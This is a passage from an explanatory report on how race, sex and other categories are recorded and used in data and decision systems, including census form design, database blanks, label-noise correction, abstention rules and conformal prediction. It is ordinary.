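With the actual prices, however, the inferred labels gave a gap of $3.42, which is 29 per cent too large. Allowing for other factors reduced both versions of the gap but did not bring them together:

| Factors the audit allows for | Gap with self-reported race | Gap with inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

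The gap grew because a voter's address affects both the label and the price, as in Chen and colleagues' invented town. A white voter in a mostly Black area is more likely than other white voters to be labeled Black, and also pays that area's higher price.

The errors followed this pattern across the study's 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above its proportional share, the number of voters labelled Black minus the true number rose by about 22. Xin and colleagues define this difference as the true number minus the labelled number, but their published totals fit only the order used here.

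They also prove that mislabelling must reduce the variation between groups if the errors balance, meaning that as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. They describe the errors in North Carolina as comparatively balanced, but the method labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and only 82,036 white voters as Black. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to these data, although the calculation with group averages still shows the reduction.

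The direction of the distortion could determine whether an insurer passes an audit. If a regulator allowed a gap of $3 a month, this market would pass with self-reported race but fail with inferred race. The distortion may be a different size at a real insurer, because only ZIP code, age and gender affect the price in these data, which gives errors linked to address an unusually large effect. Among Asian and Hispanic voters, the two methods differed by no more than about 5 per cent once the audit allowed for other factors.

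### What an auditor can do about it

Xin and colleagues do not propose a correction, and a simple one would increase the error in this case. An auditor who knew that mixing had reduced the gap from $2.66 to $1.71 might try to compensate by multiplying the inferred result by 2.66/1.71. That would give about $5.30, twice the true gap.

They point instead to other researchers' methods, such as BIRDiE, which uses the extra information in surnames to estimate the gap. It assumes that surnames have no further connection with the outcome once race, location and the other recorded factors are known. That assumption holds in the North Carolina data, because two people of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code get the same price whatever their names. It would fail if a company treated customers differently because of their names, which is one form of discrimination an auditor might be looking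 for.

Another approach calculates the smallest and largest gaps that fit the available data. The range may be too wide to settle a dispute, but it shows the uncertainty, which a single number would not. Xin and colleagues also suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without revealing it to the insurer. This avoids having to infer race, provided enough people agree to report it. Where only inferred race is available, they recommend using the audit to identify possible problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

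### Whether race labels can be ground truth

Xin and colleagues treat self-reported race as the true value. Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that no race label is a stable ground truth. They see race as a social status that institutions assign to people, and a label as a record of one assignment at a particular time and place.

Because the US census has changed its race categories, the same woman could have had several correct values for race during her lifetime without any change in her ancestry. In 1890 the census counted people of mixed Black and white descent in separate categories, including "mulatto" and, for someone with one Black grandparent, "quadroon". It dropped these categories in 1900, used "mulatto" again in 1910 and 1920, and dropped it in 1930, when any known African ancestry made a person "Negro". Since 2000, people have been able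 to choose more than one race.

Benthall and Haynes apply this to a well-known audit of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The audit found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The race labels came from a Florida sheriff's office, which had marked 343 of the defendants as "Other". Researchers debated the program's error rates at length but largely ignored how the office had assigned race. Benthall and Haynes want every race label in a dataset to come with a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

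Their deeper concern is that using racial categories, even to make a system fairer, reinforces the idea that race is a natural property of people. They suggest having software look for groups that are segregated by neighbourhood or social network, using facts such as appearance, class and ancestry. A fairness method could then treat these groups alike without using official racial categories.

A system that ignores race also stops measuring racial inequality. This is the best objection to the proposal, and its proponents partly make it themselves. Groups found by software might not match the people whom a biased employer or landlord turns away, and could hide the pattern of rejections. In North Carolina, software that grouped people mainly by neighbourhood would find large differences in price, but it could not show how those differences affected Black people living in mostly white areas.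 The proposal also requires sensitive data, possibly including photographs, which many organisations should not hold.

An unstable category can still record how an institution treated someone. The transplant correction relied on this, because hospitals had to identify the Black patients on their lists before they could look for the effect of the multiplier. The hospital needs to know whether a laboratory once recorded the patient as Black and raised the estimate. The patient's current answer to a question about race is only a rough guide to that, especially if the patient has mixed ancestry. Benthall and Haynes want datasets to keep this kind of detail.

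## How forms and databases can represent cases that do not fit

Hospitals could correct their transplant waiting lists only where somebody had kept the old laboratory results. A database's schema determines what its records can hold, and designers can make room for people who don't fit in several ways. They can record why a field is blank, change the list of options, accept several answers or free text, and store a date and a source with each value. The best-tested of these changes is a combined question on race and ethnicity, which greatly reduced how many people ended up in a catch-all category. The US government adopted it in 2024 but has since put much of the change on hold.

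### What a blank means

*Missing information (applicable and inapplicable) in relational databases* (SIGMOD Record, 1986) distinguishes between two reasons for a gap in a record. A value may exist but be missing, such as the birth date of an unconscious patient, or the field may not apply, such as a spouse's name for an unmarried person. E. F. Codd, who wrote the paper and devised the relational model behind most business databases, wanted databases to mark the two cases differently.

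SQL, the language most of these databases use, has a single marker, NULL, for both. Comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown" instead of true or false. *Querying Relational Databases with Null Values* illustrates the problem with a search for students whose grade average is either below 3.0 or at least 3.0. The search should find every student, but it may leave out those with no average on file.

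Extra markers also create problems. *Querying Relational Databases with Null Values* also mentions data that nobody can know and data that the database may not include, and each type needs its own rules. Even Codd's two markers give a comparison four possible results instead of three. This complexity probably helps explain why SQL has only one marker.

A blank can therefore change a decision in ways that nobody intended. Suppose an insurer refuses a cervical screening claim if the patient's sex is anything other than F:

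`if sex <> 'F', then reject`

In SQL, a blank makes this comparison unknown, so the rule doesn't apply and the insurer pays. In Python, the equivalent test on an empty value is true, so the insurer refuses. An insurer that moved its rules from one language to the other could reverse its treatment of every blank without any change in company policy.

The builders of a learned model also have to decide what to do with blanks. They can fill them with the most common answer, but at Rush, the Chicago hospital where most gender identity fields were empty, this would create three invented values for every real one. They can also treat "blank" as its own category, which lets the model learn whatever the blanks have in common. If staff rarely question unconscious patients, for example, a blank may predict death. That pattern would weaken as soon as the hospital began asking relatives.

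The right response to a blank depends on how it arose. A clinic might have no date on file for a patient's last cervical screening for any of these reasons:

| What happened | What the reminder program should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked | Prompt staff to ask at the next visit |
| The patient declined to answer | Offer information without asking again each time |
| The patient had a test but can't remember when | Request the old laboratory record |
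| The patient has never had a test | Send an invitation |
| The patient has no cervix | Send nothing |

A program that treats every blank as an overdue test will invite all five patients. A second field for the reason a result is blank would fix this, but only if staff fill it in.

### Testing a new list of options

The US census has long asked one question about Hispanic origin and another about race. The second includes "some other race" for people who don't find themselves on the list. The Census Bureau intended this to be a small group, but by 2000 it was the third largest. Bentley and Jones, researchers at the Bureau, explain in a video presentation that most of the people in it were Hispanic and did not identify with any of the listed races. By 2020 it had overtaken the Black category, with 49.9 million people choosing it alone or with another race, according to *Census Bureau Research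 and Evidence Related to Federal Race and Ethnicity Data* (Peña and Rios-Vargas, 2023).

In an experiment during the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau put "Hispanic" on the same list as the races. This reduced the share of people in "some other race" from 7 per cent to under 0.5 per cent.

The Bureau repeated the comparison in the 2015 National Content Test, using a national sample of 1.2 million addresses that included extra households from smaller groups. The response rate was 51.9 per cent. The Bureau compared separate questions with two versions of a combined question, one with write-in lines and one that also had checkboxes for detailed groups such as Chinese or Mexican.

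Both combined versions again produced fewer "some other race" answers and fewer blanks. Non-Hispanic groups stayed about the same size. About 70 per cent of Hispanic respondents ticked only "Hispanic". Bentley and Jones attribute part of the difference to how the Bureau edits Hispanic answers, but think most of it arose because Hispanic people could find a category for themselves.

The Bureau also phoned some respondents to ask about their background in more detail, because fewer leftover answers do not prove that the new answers are better. *Collecting and Analyzing Data for the Multiracial Population in the United States* (Jones, 2017) reports that the Bureau selected about one respondent in eight and that 56.5 per cent of those selected took part. According to a Census Bureau briefing, the calls confirmed that people who had ticked only "Hispanic" preferred to identify that way. The Census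 Bureau (2018) reported that the results of a 2016 test in another survey also favoured the combined question.

The main objection to the combined form was that people who are both Black and Hispanic might tick only "Hispanic". The 2015 test did not find this. Among Hispanic respondents, 1.5 per cent gave Black as their only race on the separate questions, compared with 1.8 per cent on the checkbox version. In later interviews with Afro-Latino people, however, about half ticked only "Hispanic" on the combined form, although they had ticked both when they signed up.

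Both findings can be true. The total hardly changed in the test, even though the interviews show that some people's answers depend on the form. That dependence is a smaller problem for a national estimate than for a program that uses one form to make a decision about one person.

### The 2024 standard and its present status

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal statistics, made the combined race and ethnicity question the standard for federal agencies in its *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*. The question has seven main categories, including a new one for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the previous standard counted as white. People can select as many categories as apply, and agencies must normally collect data on more detailed groups as well.

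OMB also had to decide whom the new category covered. Some members of the public wanted it to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. OMB declined, because most people with these identities in the 2015 test had not chosen the category when it was available.

The wording of a form's instructions can also affect how many people select more than one group. The 2015 test supported new instructions that included "Note, you may report more than one group." Later research found that this sentence considerably reduced the number of people who selected several groups, so OMB left it out.

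The standard remains formally in force, but its future is doubtful. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the standard's provisions "continue to be in effect" and gave agencies more time to comply. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in December that officials were considering not using the new categories. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then postponed the deadline for agencies' plans to March 2027. Full compliance is due by 28 September 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*.

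In May 2026 the Census Bureau said it would use the 1997 categories in the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that only the month before, the Bureau had confirmed its plan to use the new categories in 2027.

The Bureau went further in September, when it proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the main census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states should be "colorblind". *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports the practical arguments that a shorter form might encourage more people to respond and that government records could supply some of the information. The annual survey would still ask about race.

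The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the proposal drew nearly 150,000 comments. Of the first 52,424 that the government published, 86 per cent opposed it, although commenters are not a representative sample. The Bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026).

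The Census Bureau hasn't said whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the census would inherit errors like those in Florida's hospital data, which misclassified most American Indian and Alaska Native mothers. A record that uses only the 1997 categories also cannot identify a Lebanese American as anything but white.

### Write-in answers and multiple selections

A write-in line accepts answers that the designers did not foresee, but most programs can't use the text until someone has coded it, which the Census Bureau (2024) defines as giving each response a number. In a proposed Census Bureau code list, Italian is 1206, Sardinian is 1207 and Sicilian is 1208, all within the range for "Italian". The published count combines them, but the separate codes let researchers check how many people wrote "Sicilian". An organisation that stored only the final category could not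 recover that count.

Changes in coding can look like changes in the population. If someone ticks "White" and writes a Hispanic origin beside it, the Census Bureau may classify the person as both white and "some other race". Among Hispanic people, the share with this combination rose from 2.7 per cent in 2010 to 28.6 per cent in 2020, while the share classified as white alone fell from 47.4 to 17.6 per cent. The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million to 33.8 million. Contreras reports that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of this increase to better question design, coding and processing. A model trained on the 2010 data could make errors on the 2020 data, because many people with the same background have different codes in the two censuses.

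Letting people tick more than one category raises another problem, since most tables need to put each person in just one. Suppose an insurer refuses claims from 6 of the 60 members who ticked only "Black", 3 of the 30 who ticked only "Hispanic" and 4 of the 10 who ticked both.

| Counting method | Black members refused | Hispanic members refused | Members with two or more groups refused |
|---|---|---|---|
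| Count people with several groups separately | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Count people in every group they ticked | 10 of 70 (14%) | 7 of 40 (18%) | – |
| Count anyone who ticked "Hispanic" only as Hispanic | 6 of 60 (10%) | 7 of 40 (18%) | – |

Only the first method shows the 40 per cent refusal rate. In a larger population, the last column would mix these ten people with people in every other combination. Peña and Rios-Vargas found the third method in important tables used to enforce civil rights and voting rights. The 2024 standard would end its use in most federal tables, because agencies may no longer apply different counting rules to different groups in the same table.

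### Dates and sources

A richer list doesn't prevent a value from going out of date. For that, a database can store several values for one field, each with its own dates and source. Take the invented woman whose Social Security record still listed her as a noncitizen after she had naturalised. A better record might look like this:

| Value | True from | True until | Date entered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
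| Noncitizen | 2 March 2009 | 12 June 2018 | 9 March 2009 | Visa |
| Citizen | 12 June 2018 | – | 20 October 2025 | Naturalisation certificate |

The first two date columns show when each value was true, and the third shows when the agency learned of it. If an election office flagged her in September 2025, an auditor could see that she was already a citizen but that the agency's file didn't yet show it. If a clerk had instead mistyped her status in 2009, the agency would mark the first row as an error. If staff overwrote a single field instead, an auditor couldn't tell whether her status had changed or a mistake had been corrected.

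The source column helps officials avoid mistaking copied entries for independent evidence. If a second agency imports the word "noncitizen" along with its source, an official can see that both entries come from the same 2009 visa.

Start dates are less useful when there is no clear event to record. Bentley and Jones describe people who report being white and Native Hawaiian on one occasion and only one of the two on another. Their ancestry hasn't changed, but a start date would suggest that something happened that day. The only date the database should store for such an answer is the date the person gave it.

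For surveys, the 2024 standard requires federal agencies to state whether people reported their own race or someone else reported it for them, and how the agency coded the answers and filled in missing data. For other federal data products, it strongly encourages this disclosure but does not require it. Those products probably include many of the administrative files that decision systems use.

### Code sets that drift apart

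Two organisations can follow the same standard and still use different codes, because lists change between versions. In *Clarification on USCDI v3 Data Element Value Sets*, a post in a forum for testers of health record software, Yella (2025) asked which of two official sources to follow for sex, gender identity and sexual orientation, because their lists did not match. For sexual orientation, one had "Asked But Declined" and the other had "Asked But Unknown". Another member suggested checking the version numbers and waiting for the government's guide to return after a shutdown.

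If a clinic sends "declined" to a hospital whose list has only "unknown", the hospital's record won't show that the patient refused to answer, and its staff may ask again.

Storing the version with each code would let a program look up what the code meant at the time, but it would not make the old and new values equivalent. Statisticians use a method called bridging to estimate how people in an old category would answer a new question. Suppose a survey finds that 2 per cent of people recorded as white under the old list would choose Middle Eastern or North African. An agency with 100,000 such records can estimate that about 2,000 people belong in the new category, but it can't tell which ones, so bridging is suitable for statistics but not for decisions about individuals.

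### Assumptions in compulsory fields

Names show how a schema can exclude people even without a fixed list of values. In 2010 the programmer Patrick McKenzie published *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, a list of assumptions that he considered wrong. Its opening, quoted in Durusau (2014), describes how a computer system told John Graham-Cumming that his surname contained invalid characters.

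McKenzie's list includes the assumptions that names never change and that they have an order. The last assumption in jm3's edited copy is "People have names", which is false for a newborn whose parents haven't chosen one. Willison (2010) pointed out that Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had separate first and last names built into its user accounts. Developers who used it could adopt that assumption without considering it.

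If a form requires both a first and a last name, a clerk registering a patient who has only one name may type "Unknown" in the first-name box. The software accepts this as a first name. A program that matches records by name and birth date may then confuse the patient with someone else the clinic has registered as "Unknown".

McKenzie gave examples but did not measure how often these assumptions fail. When contributors to a health data standard considered linking to the list, Costa Teixeira (2021), in *Names*, thought it could raise awareness but knew of no authoritative source on the subject. Strict checks also catch mistakes. Most digits that people type in a name box are probably errors, so a form that accepts them all will let in more errors than unusual names.

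One possible compromise is to prompt people once and then let them continue, as the website in the 2015 census test did when someone skipped a question. About 2 per cent of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question online, compared with 27 per cent on paper. The prompt may not explain the whole difference, because different people use the internet and paper forms, but Bentley and Jones considered it very successful. A name field could similarly display "Is this correct?" and accept the answer.

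### What more detail costs

Dividing people into more groups leaves fewer in each. If an insurer refuses 10 per cent of claims in a sample of 400, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If an auditor splits the sample into eight groups of 50, the margin for each is about 8 points, too wide to detect most differences. OMB chose the largest groups for its detailed checkboxes partly for this reason. A learned model has the same problem with rare values because it has few examples of them.

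More detailed records also make people in small groups easier to identify. Respondents who can select one or more of seven race and ethnicity categories have 127 possible combinations, so a table of every combination could reveal individuals in a small town. OMB lets agencies apply to collect only the seven main categories if the burden or privacy risk of collecting more detail outweighs the benefit. A dated history carries a similar risk, because a transgender patient's old M remains visible after the change to F. The database could restrict access to the history, but then some programs would again have only the current value.

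Data are harder to compare when only some organisations adopt a new category. To calculate a disease rate, researchers divide the number of cases by the population, and both counts must define the group in the same way. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) estimates that population at 3.1 to 5.2 million in 2024, depending on whether people are counted by ancestry, race or other factors. If hospitals recorded 500 cases of a disease in this group, the rate would be 161 per million using the lowest estimate and 96 per million using the highest.

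Some opponents object to the purpose of the categories. Talking Points Memo quotes the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, which argues that finer racial categories provide the basis for discriminatory policies. This objection concerns what governments should do with the data, so making the form more accurate would not resolve it.

These drawbacks are a reason to add detail only where a decision depends on it. For example, a cervical screening program needs one field recording whether a person has a cervix rather than a longer list of genders.

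### Language models that must fill a fixed list

Organisations can also use language models to fill in forms, for example by extracting a patient's details from a doctor's letter. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. To guarantee a valid answer, the surrounding software can block any piece that doesn't fit a permitted answer and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

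Suppose a model fills in a form from a letter that never mentions the patient's sex. If it could answer freely, it would give "not stated" a probability of 90 per cent, F 6 per cent and M 4 per cent. If the form permits only F and M, their probabilities rise to 60 and 40 per cent. Software that always takes the most probable option then enters F, and the database records this guess in the same way as an answer the patient gave.

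Adding "not stated" to the list makes a correct answer possible, but the model still has to choose it at the right times. Developers can test this by running the same letters through both versions of the form. Imagine 1,000 letters, of which 300 don't mention the patient's sex:

| Form | Invented values in the 300 silent letters | Stated values missed in the other 700 |
|---|---|---|
| F or M | 300 | 0 |
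| F, M or "not stated" | 60 | 35 |

In this invented result, the extra option prevents 240 false entries but loses 35 true ones. The developers need both counts because a model that always answered "not stated" would make no false entries but would be useless. They also need letters that describe someone who is neither male nor female. A form whose only extra value is "not stated" would record such a letter as omitting the information, much as NULL merges Codd's two kinds of gap.

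The form could also require the model to quote evidence for its answer from the letter, so that a program can check whether the quoted words appear there. This would catch some invented values and give each entry a source, but it would not show that the words support the answer. A model might copy "Mr" as evidence for M, and the insurer still wouldn't know whether the patient has a cervix.

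## What a decision system should optimise when a category may not fit

Even with better forms, programs will still hold some values that are wrong, outdated or ill-fitting, so a decision system needs a rule for acting on them. Developers usually train models to agree with past records as often as possible, which is a poor objective when those records are faulty. A better objective is to minimise the expected harm and expense of mistakes and checks, including those borne by the person the decision affects. Five methods help with parts of this problem.

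| Method | What the system does | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Adjusts training for known error rates | Wrong labels | People for whom no label is right |
| Abstention | Passes a case on when a check is cheapest | Costly guesses | Wrong probabilities and the burden of checks |
| Conformal prediction | Lists every plausible value | False precision | Values missing from the list |
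| A "none of these" hypothesis | Learns less from data that no value explains | False certainty | The right answer, which is still unknown |
| Replacing the field | Records the fact the decision depends on | Ill-fitting categories | Blank, wrong and stale entries |

### Correcting the training labels

If developers know how often their labels are wrong, they can allow for it during training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this, both using a confusion matrix that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label.

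Suppose an insurer has refused 30 per cent of valid claims and paid 5 per cent of invalid ones. During training, a model gives one past claim an 80 per cent chance of being valid. "Forward" correction turns this into a prediction about the record:

`chance that the record says "paid" = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.57`

When the recorded outcome is "refused", ordinary training penalises the model for giving that answer a chance of only 20 per cent. The corrected version uses 43 per cent, which roughly halves the penalty under log loss. "Backward" correction leaves the prediction unchanged and uses the inverse of the matrix to reweight the penalties. The penalty for a recorded refusal is then 1.08 times the penalty for an invalid claim minus 0.08 times the penalty for a valid one.

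Patrini and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, both methods lead to the model that correct labels would have produced. Forward correction did better in their experiments, most of which used images or film reviews whose labels they had deliberately corrupted.

The proofs require an invertible matrix, and a strict edit doesn't produce one. If the insurer refuses every claim with an M, the valid and invalid ones all have the same label, and no calculation can separate them. The method also assumes that the error rate depends only on the true label. Here it depends on the sex field, because the edit refuses all the valid claims with an M and none with an F. A single matrix for all claims would show that the insurer had refused only 0.06 per cent of valid ones, so the correction would change almost nothing.

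*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods based on a confusion matrix did much worse when errors depended on the individual case. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) offers a way to estimate the matrix with guarantees, but it still assumes that errors depend only on the true label.

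Forward correction may fail even when its matrix of error rates is perfect. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave the method the exact error rates for image datasets. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until the method was no better than no correction. A large network can eventually memorise each label. For a single claim marked "refused", the corrected penalty is lowest when the model is certain that the claim was invalid, because the insurer refuses invalid claims more often than valid ones. The network therefore ends up repeating the records. A small model fitted to millions of claims is at less risk because it can't memorise them all.

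Patrini's method also does not correct errors in inputs, such as the sex field on a claim. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) provides a correction for ordinary regression that needs the error rates and the true share of people in each category, but not any individual's true category.

None of these methods can identify the people whose labels are wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a "lottery of mistakes". In its example, 10 per cent of patients have a disease and the test misses a tenth of them. Only 1 per cent of the results are wrong, but any patient with a negative result could be one the test missed. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest generating many plausible corrected versions of the data and training a model on each. If the models' predictions for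 a patient differ, the system can withhold a decision.

Loss correction, like the auditors' methods, works only if one of the available categories is correct for each person. If patient records must say M or F, the confusion matrix has no row for a non-binary patient.

### Abstaining when a check is cheaper

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the standard rule for when a system should abstain. In the rule's general form, the system estimates the probability of each possible state of the facts, calculates the expected loss from each action, including manual review, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

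Take a claim whose sex field conflicts with the procedure. Suppose that wrongly denying a valid claim costs 1,000, wrongly paying an invalid one costs 200, and a review costs 30 and always finds the right answer. If *p* is the chance that the claim is valid, the expected costs are:

`deny: 1,000 × p`

`pay: 200 × (1 − p)`

`review: 30`

Denial is cheaper than review if *p* is below 0.03, and payment is cheaper than review if *p* is above 0.85. Between those values, the insurer should review the claim. The table applies the rule to three mixtures of valid claims and billing errors from the earlier illustrations.

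| Valid claims among those in conflict | Deny | Review | Pay | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 | 30 | 198 | Deny |
| 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 | 30 | 80 | Review |
| 600 of 700 (86%) | 857 | 30 | 29 | Pay |

An edit that always denies behaves as if *p* were below 0.03. In the second row, denying every claim costs 20 times as much as reviewing every claim. Once better data entry removes three-quarters of the billing errors, as in the third row, the best action changes from review to payment, but an insurer that never recalculates *p* will keep denying claims.

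The result of Chow's rule, and how fair it is, also depends on whose costs the insurer counts. Most of the 1,000 cost of a wrong denial falls on the patient, who may pay the bill or go without care. If a wrong denial costs the insurer only 20 in phone calls and paperwork, denial is always cheaper for it than a review, and it would deny every claim with less than a 91 per cent chance of being valid.

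It also needs a sound estimate of *p*. In the earlier example of a learned model, the insurer refused 990 of 1,000 claims, although 600 were valid. A model trained on those decisions would estimate *p* at about 0.01 and deny every claim. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help with modest errors, but hardly with an estimate of 1 per cent when the true figure is 60 per cent.

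A small audit would help more. If the insurer spent 3,000 reviewing 100 of the conflicting claims at random and found 60 valid, the true share of valid claims would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent, and review would be the right choice anywhere in that range.

More data of the same kind would not remove the need to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: novelty, when a case is unlike anything in the training data, and ambiguity, which can arise because the inputs lack the information that would settle the case. Two men recorded as M may have identical claims for cervical screening, although only one has a cervix. A million more such claims would improve the estimate of *p* but would not show which of the two has a cervix.

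### Reviewers, fraud and gaming

Real reviewers make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, includes a simulation in which a model alone was right 92.7 per cent of the time. Compared with that, passing its doubtful cases to reviewers who were 95 per cent accurate raised accuracy to 93.6 per cent, but using reviewers who were 90 per cent accurate lowered it to 91.3 per cent.

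The same can happen with claims. At *p* = 0.6, a reviewer who gets one claim in ten wrong adds 68 to the expected cost of a review, bringing it to 98, which is more than the 80 it costs to pay the claim unseen. If the reviewer gets one in twenty wrong, a review costs 64 and is still the best choice.

Abstention can make reviewers less accurate. In the user study for *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants did worse on whichever class made up most of their queue. After a long run of identical answers, they seemed more likely to switch to a wrong one. A clerk who has approved 15 conflicting claims in a row may suspect the next one for no good reason. Telling reviewers to expect an uneven mix of classes might help.

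The cost of a review also doesn't stay at 30 when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats it as depending on how busy the experts are. The paper also points out that the system learns the truth only about the cases it passes on. An insurer that reviews no claims with an estimated *p* below 0.03 will never discover that its estimate was too low, so it should check a few random claims that it would otherwise deny or pay automatically.

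These random checks also help answer the objection that a softer rule invites fraud. If clinics learn that the insurer pays a certain kind of conflicting claim, some may submit more claims of that kind. Suppose each wrongly paid claim encourages two more like it, which raises the cost of a wrong payment from 200 to 600. The threshold for automatic payment rises from 0.85 to 0.95, but the threshold for denial stays at 0.03 because it depends only on the costs of a review and of a wrong denial. Concern about fraud is therefore a reason to review more claims. It justifies automatic denial only if false claims become so common that fewer than 3 per cent of the conflicting claims are valid, or if the insurer can't find enough reviewers.

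### Who has to wait

Reviews also burden patients, and the burden falls on the same people each time. In the screening example, the insurer would review every claim with an M and pay the 999,000 claims with an F immediately. If the delay costs each patient 60, the full cost of a review is 90, and at *p* = 0.6 the insurer should pay the claim without review. An insurer will review too many claims if its objective leaves out the cost of delay to patients.

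Abstaining when a model's confidence is low can spread the burden just as unevenly. According to *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a system abstains equally often for every group at every threshold only if its confidence score is independent of group. This is hard to achieve because a model usually has less data about small groups.

A group can also be harmed in the opposite way, when a model is confident but wrong about its members and so never passes them to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five, but the worst-served group gained less than the others or lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model abstained on half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent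 for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a test on hair colour, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

The X-ray dataset, where the task was to find fluid around the lungs, shows how this happens. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and confidently miss patients who don't have one yet, even though they most need a diagnosis. A claims model could similarly learn that an M beside a screening code means a mistake. It would then classify a transgender man's claim as a mistake with high confidence, so abstention wouldn't help him.

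Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading cues, so their results don't show how common the problem is. As a partial remedy, they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, and abstaining then helped all the groups. This training requires data on which group each person belongs to, which administrative records often lack.

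Uneven abstention may also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies British discrimination law to invented cases about credit and reoffending. In its version of abstention, the program withholds uncertain predictions and a person decides without them. People from under-represented groups then face slower and less consistent decisions more often, a disadvantage that Sargeant and colleagues think the Equality Act 2010 could cover. They prefer to show the official every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. That is probably easier to defend in court, but they concede that nobody knows whether it leads to better decisions. People often follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, so an official who sees "reject (uncertain)" may ignore the warning and reject.

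### Returning a set of values

A program can also give every plausible answer instead of choosing one. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee. The developers take records that they didn't use for training and whose correct values they know, and note the probability the model gave each correct value. They then set a cut-off that most of these probabilities exceed. For a new case, the program lists every value whose probability is above the cut-off.

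Suppose the developers want the list to contain the right value 90 per cent of the time and have 99 checked records. They rank the records by the probability the model gave to the correct value, from highest to lowest, and take the 90th as the cut-off. The list for a new patient includes every value with at least that probability. If the cut-off is 20 per cent, a patient with 95 per cent for F and 5 per cent for M gets the list {F}. A patient with 60 and 40 per cent gets {F, M}, so the program should ask. As long as new cases come from the same population as the checked ones, the 90 per cent guarantee holds for any model, although a poor one produces longer lists.

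The 90 per cent coverage is an average over all patients. If the list contains the right value only half the time for 5 per cent of patients, and about 92 per cent of the time for the rest, the overall figure is still 90 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of this pattern. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that no useful method can guarantee even approximately the same coverage for every possible subgroup without further assumptions, although developers can guarantee it for groups they define in advance. To do so, they would need to know who is in each group, so the system would again depend on the category field.

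Equal coverage may not be the right aim. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials in which people did three difficult classification tasks with or without a model's lists. The lists helped more with some groups of cases than others, and equalising coverage widened the gap. To reach 90 per cent coverage on a hard group, the program has to give longer lists, which are less useful to the person choosing from them. Cresswell and colleagues recommend lists of equal length instead.

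The guarantee also holds only for the labels that the developers used as ground truth. If they calibrate on the insurer's past decisions, the list {refuse} matches the records for 99 per cent of the 1,000 screening claims but is actually right for 40 per cent. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that coverage of noisy labels does not generally extend to the true ones. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to correct the cut-off if the error rates are known and don't depend on the individual case, an assumption that the sex edit breaks.

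A list also doesn't account for costs. With a cut-off of 0.2, a claim with a 19 per cent chance of being valid gets the list {invalid}. An insurer would expect to lose 190 by denying the claim and 30 by reviewing it.

The most serious gap concerns people whose correct value isn't among the options. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the usual method can't be right more often than the share of new cases whose label has already appeared in the data. In one of their examples, half of the new cases have a label that hasn't appeared before, so a method with a nominal guarantee of 90 per cent is right at most 50 per cent of the time. They add a "joker" to the list of possible labels when the right one may be new. To decide when to add it, they build on an old method that uses the number of species a naturalist has found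 only once to estimate how many are still to be found.

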